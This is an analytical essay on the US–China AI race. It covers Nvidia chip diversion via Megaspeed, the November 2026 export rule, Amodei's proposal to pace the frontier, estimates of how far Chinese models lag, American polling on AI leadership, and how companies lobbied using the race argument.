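Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Selling computing power this way could be legal, but investigators also suspected Megaspeed of illegally sending some of the chips to China.

The Commerce and Justice departments gave a timeline in a joint statement reported by Tang. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore was investigating whether someone had falsely declared that servers were going to Malaysia, while Malaysia was investigating whether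 the chips had left the country after arriving. In mid-November 2026 the American departments still referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had pressed for action for months and that Commerce had obstructed it. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce had paused its inquiry after a call from Nvidia's top lawyer. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce. The reported Nvidia call fits the interest explanation. On Trump's account, the government gave up some control for diplomacy, and beliefs about who was ahead in AI had little to do with the delay.

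The total number of diverted chips is also in dispute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. They point out that the servers China records as coming from Taiwan are worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent. The category also includes servers that anyone may sell. Prices are better evidence of diversion, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

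### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department announced the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing score of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. The 25,000 chips used to train GPT-4, a leading American model in 2023, would have scored about 125 million if they were A100s, roughly ten times the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several small sites, because linked data centres count as one.

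The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, though buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's. It also formally repeals most of Biden's diffusion rule, including its control on the weights of American models.

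The Commerce Department's rule aims to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), calls the United States "the global leader" and does not warn of decline, although it came four months after the alarm of July. It states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

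The early effects were large. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's estimate that up to a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power had come from chips abroad. The newspaper added that American companies, which were struggling to build data centres at home, might now get those chips. A Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. The Commerce Department has little authority over this because nothing is exported.

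### Rhodium's two scenarios

In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Goujon and Reynolds estimated how the two approaches would change the computing gap by 2030. They measured the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, Washington stops unlicensed rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how quickly China's own chip production grows.

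| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

If rentals supplied a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power, ending them would by itself widen a sixfold gap to eightfold (6 ÷ 0.75). For the gap to reach twelvefold, the other measures would also have to work, or American companies would have to take over many of the chips that Chinese companies lose.

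For any given rate of Chinese chip production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But advocates of chip sales argue that the policy affects that rate. If enforcement drives China to build factories quickly, and sales would have kept it from doing so, the comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and the transactional policy with slow growth. The US lead in 2030 is then fivefold under both, but in 2027 it is twelvefold under enforcement and sevenfold under the transactional policy. As with Biden's controls, the choice then depends on how soon one expects AI to become decisive. Someone who expects nothing decisive before 2030 might prefer the sales revenue, and could add that Washington could still cut off the computing power China rents.

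Goujon and Reynolds thought the administration would most likely take a muddled course between the two, because it feared Chinese retaliation and its advisers kept gaining and losing influence. They warned that this course had its own drawback, since Beijing would continue towards self-reliance either way. They also thought either policy required an end to smuggling and unregulated rentals, since a government cannot sell access as a privilege while customers can get the same thing without permission.

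### Amodei's case for slowing both countries

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that safety research needed time to keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the call, Huang opposed it, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took it up.

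The same essay called on Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling and remote access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a complete pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed a law with testing, audits and a speed limit. The limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

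Suppose American companies are six months ahead and produce two such models a year. If each 90-day wait delays the next model by 90 days, the companies lose about 180 days a year, and their lead is gone after twelve months. The real loss would be smaller, since other research continues during the wait. If export controls also delay Chinese laboratories by 180 days a year, the lead stays at six months. Rhodium Group draws the same conclusion from Amodei's position, that the United States can slow down without losing its lead only if something slows China too.

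The argument assumes that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down somewhat, but not far enough to slow down as much as it likes. It treats the lead partly as time for safety work, whereas Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead for military and economic reasons. The argument would be much weaker if American companies were behind, because slowing down would leave them further behind. It would also be much weaker if they were ten years ahead, because they could slow down without restricting China at all.

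It is uncertain whether chip controls would slow China by the right amount, given how close the July models came. The controls may also make the third step of the plan harder. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility in September. Still, the White House set up a hotline with China for AI incidents that month, so the two governments could cooperate on safety to some extent while the chip controls were in force.

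Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He sees a contradiction in Amodei's fears, because if advanced AI may escape human control, the country that builds it first may not control it. Amodei's speed limit is partly a response to that problem, but it does not explain why the American lead would be decisive.

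Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that regulated companies shape to protect themselves from competitors, according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*. Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A leading company benefits if every company stops, and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one.

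Parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic, however. A wait before using a stronger model hurts the company with the strongest model most, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic was already observing a 14-day wait on its own. He also notes that the plan would let a government agency stop a training run, which is a lot of power to hand over for a commercial advantage. The charge of self-interest fits the chip controls better, because Anthropic sells no chips and so loses little when Nvidia cannot sell them to China, while its Chinese competitors lose a great deal.

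## Who is ahead in AI, by measurement and in American opinion

In late 2026 the best American AI models were a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States had about seven times as much AI computing power as China. But few Americans thought the United States had the more advanced AI in June 2026, and three times as many thought China did. The decline explanation holds that people call for a race because they believe their country is behind. If so, those who think China is ahead should be the most eager to win.

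### How to measure a gap in months

Researchers give each model many tests and combine the results into one score. They convert a gap in scores into a length of time by finding when the leader first reached the follower's current score. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer only through their own websites and programming interfaces. This is a rough way to compare China with the United States, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

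*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all publicly available models with 368.

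The measured gap depends on the date and index used. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could use the model on Moonshot's own service from 23 October, and counting from then gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. Willison also quoted a different index, from Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

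Public alarm has not followed these numbers closely. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. DeepSeek's R1, the "Sputnik moment" of January 2025, was 130 days behind. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 had been only 71 days behind in 2024, but it was not taken as a sign of American decline because it was American.

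The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the earlier Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its general index, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026. Within that range, Kimi could have been anywhere from worse than OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old, to better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. This comparison probably overstates the uncertainty, because some errors move every model's score in the same direction. Still, a difference of a month or two between published estimates means little.

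How many points a gap in months represents also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months, between January and May 2026, which implies that the closed models were gaining about 2 points a month. If they gained 4 points a month, a follower that stayed four months behind would trail by 16 points. Progress may already be speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 5 points above the previous record and more than the recent trend predicted.

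### Three months or nine

Estimates for particular skills vary more than those for general ability. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so the best closed models had passed 160 six to seven months earlier. By October, two American models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warned that some scores came from only a few tests.

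Two government bodies tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 level with an American model from December 2025 in general ability and with one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. On CAISI's tests, the Chinese model was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability, but Epoch AI's figures indicate the opposite, so it is hard to say whether cybersecurity is a weakness of Chinese models.

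The measured gap may depend more on whether a test is secret than on its subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests that anyone can download but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes the models look better than they are. If makers of open-weight models do this more than others, the public indexes understate the American lead.

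The table adds several results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's estimates over time.

| Source and date | What the tests cover | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
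| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

On 27 November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the gap is three months and Chinese laboratories start to advance at half the American speed, the gap will grow by half a month each month and take a year to reach nine months. If Chinese progress stopped altogether, it would take six months. The forecast therefore implies that Chinese progress will slow severely or that the gap will take a long time to reach nine months, though on private tests it may already be that large.

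How much Chinese laboratories rely on distillation is disputed. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A company that learns mainly from a rival's models can follow closely but will struggle to overtake it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, such as smuggled chips and distilled answers. They think it is more useful to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, as Amodei proposes. Chinese laboratories would slow down too if most of their progress depends on what they get from the United States, but they would soon close a three-month gap if most of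 it is their own.

All these estimates cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and a few months of secret work on either side would change the 93-day gap considerably.

### Computing power, electricity and robots

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The Chinese share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be between 290,000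 and 1.6 million. Not counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

This advantage can also be measured in time. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new computing capacity added worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes a little over two years, which would put China more than two years behind in computing power, though it is only about three months behind in models. Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference, perhaps partly with chips they rent in other countries, which these national shares do not count as Chinese.

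Chinese companies are also well behind in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the leading six earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

China is ahead in electricity and robots. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity much faster. This helps less than it might because China is short of advanced chips. American companies have the chips but struggle to find power for them. Chinese factories also install more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou 2026) reports that an American think tank found Chinese companies strong in AI for the physical world. But Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that robots still needed critical software breakthroughs before they could spread as chatbots had. Brookings' *China is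 running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese interest in such fields partly to the constraints on China's AI industry.

### Jeffrey Ding on diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Americans focus on the wrong contest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology useful in many industries, such as electricity or computing, shifts the balance of power mainly through diffusion, its spread through the whole economy. The country that uses it most widely may gain more than the country that invents it or dominates the industry that makes it.

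Suppose country A has an AI model that makes a company 40 per cent more productive, and a tenth of its companies use it. Country B has an older model that adds only 30 per cent, but four-tenths of its companies use it. If all companies are the same size, B's economy gains 12 per cent and A's gains 4, even though A has the more advanced model.

Ding bases the argument on three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain rose in the first because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery, not because it had the best scientists. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, then the most scientific of the new industries, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools through its factories and training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States stayed ahead by spreading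 computing more widely. Arora and colleagues' patent evidence fits this account, since Japanese companies lost ground in industries that had come to depend on software.

If Ding is right, a three-month lead in the best models matters little, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. It matters more whether a country has enough people with ordinary AI skills, and whether its universities and companies exchange what they know. Ding also found that China does much worse on measures of diffusion than of innovation, so people who count its papers and patents will overrate it. This is reassuring for Americans, but their own offices and factories could still be slow to adopt AI. Sullivan had a similar worry when he said that the US government was behind in using AI.

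The argument also changes what counts as losing. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The committee compares them to the Chinese telephone equipment that small American carriers bought for its low price and Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. Ding's argument implies that an American company that becomes more productive with a Chinese model adds to American economic strength. Chinese models can be both useful and dangerous, like the telephone equipment, which worked well before Washington decided it was dangerous.

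Ding's argument rests on only three cases, and the countries in them differed in many ways besides their engineers. A more serious doubt is whether AI will resemble the earlier technologies. Factories took decades to adopt electric motors because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new jobs. If AI soon does most of the work of AI researchers, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect, it might also do much of the work of adopting AI, and a lead at the frontier could turn into economic strength much faster. Some military uses hardly need diffusion. A government needs one very good model and a small team to find a serious flaw in a rival's computer networks. Ding's argument is therefore more convincing about economic growth over several decades than about a contest that ends in a few years, as some people expect.

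### Which country Americans think is ahead

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Thirty-six per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, and 18 per cent thought the two were about equal. The remaining third were not sure. The survey took place before Kimi K3 was released, so the alarm in July cannot explain the result.

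Americans already leaned this way eight years earlier. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and asked each to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 46 per cent rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52 per cent said the same of Chinese research. The difference is small, and nobody compared the two countries directly because each person rated only one. But China was then clearly behind, with about half the AI capability of the United States by Ding's estimate that year.

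People who use AI seem slightly better informed. In Pew's survey, 16 per cent of chatbot users put the United States ahead, compared with 9 per cent of non-users, though 36 per cent of each group put China ahead. Pew did not ask what kind of AI people had in mind, and someone thinking of robots or surveillance cameras could reasonably have chosen China.

### Who wants the United States to lead

Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three per cent called it extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not at all. The decline explanation predicts that groups who more often see China ahead should care more about American leadership. Pew's groups show the reverse. (Its party figures include people who lean towards a party.)

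| Group | China is more advanced | The United States is more advanced | American leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 43% | 9% | 34% |
| Republicans | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |

Beliefs about who is ahead therefore cannot explain why Republicans care more than Democrats about leading, or why men care more than women. These differences may instead reflect attitudes toward China, AI or the president who had declared a race.

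The figures still do not show that the decline explanation is wrong about individuals. A pattern among groups can differ from the pattern among the people in them, and statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to infer the second from the first. The percentages in the next table show how many people in each column call American leadership extremely or very important. They are invented, but each row reproduces Pew's real totals for the two parties.

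| Invented pattern | Democrats who put China ahead | Other Democrats | Republicans who put China ahead | Other Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who put China ahead care more | 45% | 26% | 65% | 49% |
| Those who put China ahead care less | 25% | 41% | 45% | 58% |

In the first row, people in each party who think China is ahead care much more about leading than others in their party, as the decline explanation predicts. Democrats still care less overall, because they are less concerned than Republicans who hold the same belief about China. In the second row, the decline explanation fails in both parties. Pew asked the same people both questions, so a table combining their answers would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

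Pew's published totals show that a belief that China is already ahead cannot be the whole reason for wanting American leadership, at least among Republicans. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans call American leadership extremely or very important, but only 30 per cent think China is ahead. Even if all of those 30 per cent are among the 54, another 24 per cent strongly want the United States to lead without saying that China is ahead. They make up at least 44 per cent of the Republicans who call leadership extremely or very important. The same calculation gives at least 16 per cent among all adults and no minimum among Democrats. Some of these people may still fear that China is catching up, or that the United States is declining in other ways, but Pew asked about neither.

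In the spring of 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how important American leadership in AI was and how concerned they would be if China became the leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports almost identical answers to the two questions. Thirty-seven per cent chose 10 for the importance of American leadership, and 38 per cent chose 10 for concern about China. On each question, 72 per cent chose 6 or higher.

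RAND then compared people of the same sex, education and age group who reported different levels of familiarity with AI. Those who reported more familiarity thought American leadership more important but were not significantly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that the wish to lead has more to do with the technology's opportunities, while worry about China has more to do with general attitudes to China.

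This gives some support to the stakes explanation, since people who know AI may expect more from it. But people can be familiar with AI without expecting it to give its first owner lasting power, and those who like new technology may simply want their own country to be good at it. RAND did not ask who was ahead, so its data cannot be used to test the decline explanation directly. The data do suggest that fear of China and the wish to lead are partly separate, which is a problem for any account that treats the wish to lead as a result of that fear.

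### What voters would give up to win

American voters want both AI safety and a lead over China, but most put safety first when they have to choose. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the American lead to China. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. In an earlier survey by the same company, in March 2025, a majority had also wanted to maintain the lead and slow China down.

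An older poll found much the same. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, had pollsters ask 1,040 Americans whether they preferred "a careful controlled approach" or moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. According to TIME, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The wording probably raised support for it, since the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Sixty-three per cent also wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

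People can support export controls without wanting a race. The clearest evidence is a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China. It found that 58 per cent would ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33 per cent would allow only older chips, and 9 per cent would allow sales of the best. Only half said that winning the AI race with China was very or somewhat important. (The summary gives 54 per cent, but the detailed results add up to 50.) A quarter of voters, including 35 per cent of Democrats, chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. Winning was very important to 21 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans.

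The question about chips began by stating that the United States was "far ahead of China" in them, so support for a ban did not depend on believing that America was behind. This seems to favour the explanation that people wanted to protect a lead. But when American Compass asked those who opposed some or all sales for their best reason, few chose the lead. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 17 per cent chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Forty-four per cent chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 18 per cent chose the argument that China steals technology and then drives out the companies that brought it. Among people who would sell older chips, 18 per cent chose the race argument.

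These answers do not fit neatly under any of the four explanations. Someone could want to keep a dangerous technology from an authoritarian government whether America was ahead or behind, and whether or not AI gave its first owner a permanent advantage. Supporting a ban also did not mean opposing all trade. Two-thirds of the voters wanted President Trump to seek a deal in Beijing that would increase economic cooperation, as did 55 per cent of those who took the hardest line on China.

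American Compass included the statement about the American lead for everyone it asked this question, so the results don't show how much the statement affected the answers. Measuring that effect would require including the statement for only some respondents, chosen at random.

### Experiments with race messages

Zhang and Dafoe ran such an experiment in their 2018 survey. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, then randomly divided people into four groups. One group read nothing more. Another read an article that quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two groups each read an article saying that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. One article quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using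 AI for the good of all people.

Afterwards, everyone said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages.

The message about staying ahead had little effect. Only the article with Musk's warning had a larger one, reducing agreement with military investment "by 27%". People can move along a scale of agreement without crossing from yes to no, so that figure does not necessarily mean that 27 people in every 100 changed their minds. Hawking's article made a similar warning and had little effect, so Musk himself or the wording may partly explain the result. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to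 the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

The weak effect of the message about staying ahead is poor evidence that such arguments fail. Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already heard that an arms race was starting, and the statement on military spending mentioned falling behind China, so the article may have added little to what people had just read. The experiment also took place more than four years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most Americans. In a better test today, researchers would tell one group that China is three months behind, another that it has cut the gap in half, and a third nothing about either country.

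In *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford thesis on Britain, Taiwan and Israel, Singer (2024) argues that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country faces a technological competition with an adversary. The research on Taiwan concerned its dominance in making advanced chips, which many Taiwanese see as protection against a Chinese attack. Taiwanese people therefore seem willing to bear these costs to protect a lead they already have. But few Americans think their country's survival depends on its lead in AI, so the result may not carry over to the United States.

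None of these polls gives separate results for the officials and executives who wrote the chip rules or lobbied over them, and their beliefs may be quite different from the public's. GovAI cites a 2015 comparison in which 45 per cent of the scientists in a large American association called their country's scientific achievements the best in the world, while only 15 per cent of the public did. If the views of people in government are closer to those of the scientists, many of those who call for a race could believe that America leads while the public believes that China is winning.

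## Who promotes the race, and whether China is running it

Policymakers hear calls for a race mostly from company heads, investors, officials and think tanks, not from the voters in the polls. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". At the time, Wang led Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation, opens with the advertisement and collects cases of companies using the rivalry with China to justify requests.

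### What companies asked for

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018, when senators questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2016 he had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

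In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, made a similar argument against AI laws in other states.

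In 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent it a submission that mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. According to Transformer, OpenAI cited beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and finds similar language in the submissions from Anthropic and Google.

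These cases fit the explanation that people promote the race out of self-interest, since the speakers stood to gain and spoke when a rule, budget or contract was pending. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies lobby only when there is a government decision to influence, and these cases come from an investigation into lobbying. A better test would be whether the same executives worried about China when they wanted nothing from the US government.

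Companies with opposite interests also cited competition with China to support opposite policies. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted American technology to spread around the world. But she also said that the most advanced chips should remain under export controls, which reduce AMD's sales, so her company's interests do not fully explain her position.

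The strongest evidence of insincerity among the race's promoters comes from 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's opinion, but it concerns a specific claim that the government could check.

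### The people behind the Biden controls

Company lobbying explains the October 2022 chip controls less well. Trade groups representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have opposed stricter controls, and Nvidia lost sales. Transformer instead traces the October 2022 controls to a network of researchers and officials. It cites a WIRED report that much of the key work came from people who had overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked at the AI commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

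Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had also given OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

These links show how an idea reached the government, but not that anyone promoted it for profit. A foundation that fears catastrophe has a cause to advance, and its grants went to people who already took very powerful AI seriously, which fits the stakes explanation better than the interest explanation. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that these people worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, and later mainly about China reaching AGI first. But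 the published rule gave military reasons, and Jake Sullivan said that language models changed the government's thinking only afterwards.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also supports the centre that employs the article's author. The author wrote the research paper behind the article with Transformer's editor and two others, including the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The funding makes the passages on the Biden controls more credible, because in them the author criticised a network that shared a funder with Transformer. It gives more reason for caution about the passages on SB 1047, because many people in that network want AI companies regulated. The article also wrongly dates the control on model weights to October 2022 instead of January 2025.

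### Counting race language

In an early paper on the language of the race, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They thought the talk alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, but accepted that it partly reflected real changes, such as China's national plan.

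CSET's *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. It identified descriptions of AI as a contest between countries or companies and recorded whether each one served to motivate a change, explain the world or criticise the idea of a race. Most served to explain. In the United States, the people most associated with using such descriptions to motivate change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

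*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. An automated search looked for mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". In the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, the competition frame appeared 1,702 times, compared with 480 for killer robots, 688 for mass unemployment and 670 for an economic gold rush. The competition frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its AI plan.

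Their figures by outlet suggest that companies wrote much of this language. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 per cent, compared with 105 for The New York Times. But the count includes rivalry between companies, and a press release promising customers a "strategic advantage" through AI could match the search without mentioning China.

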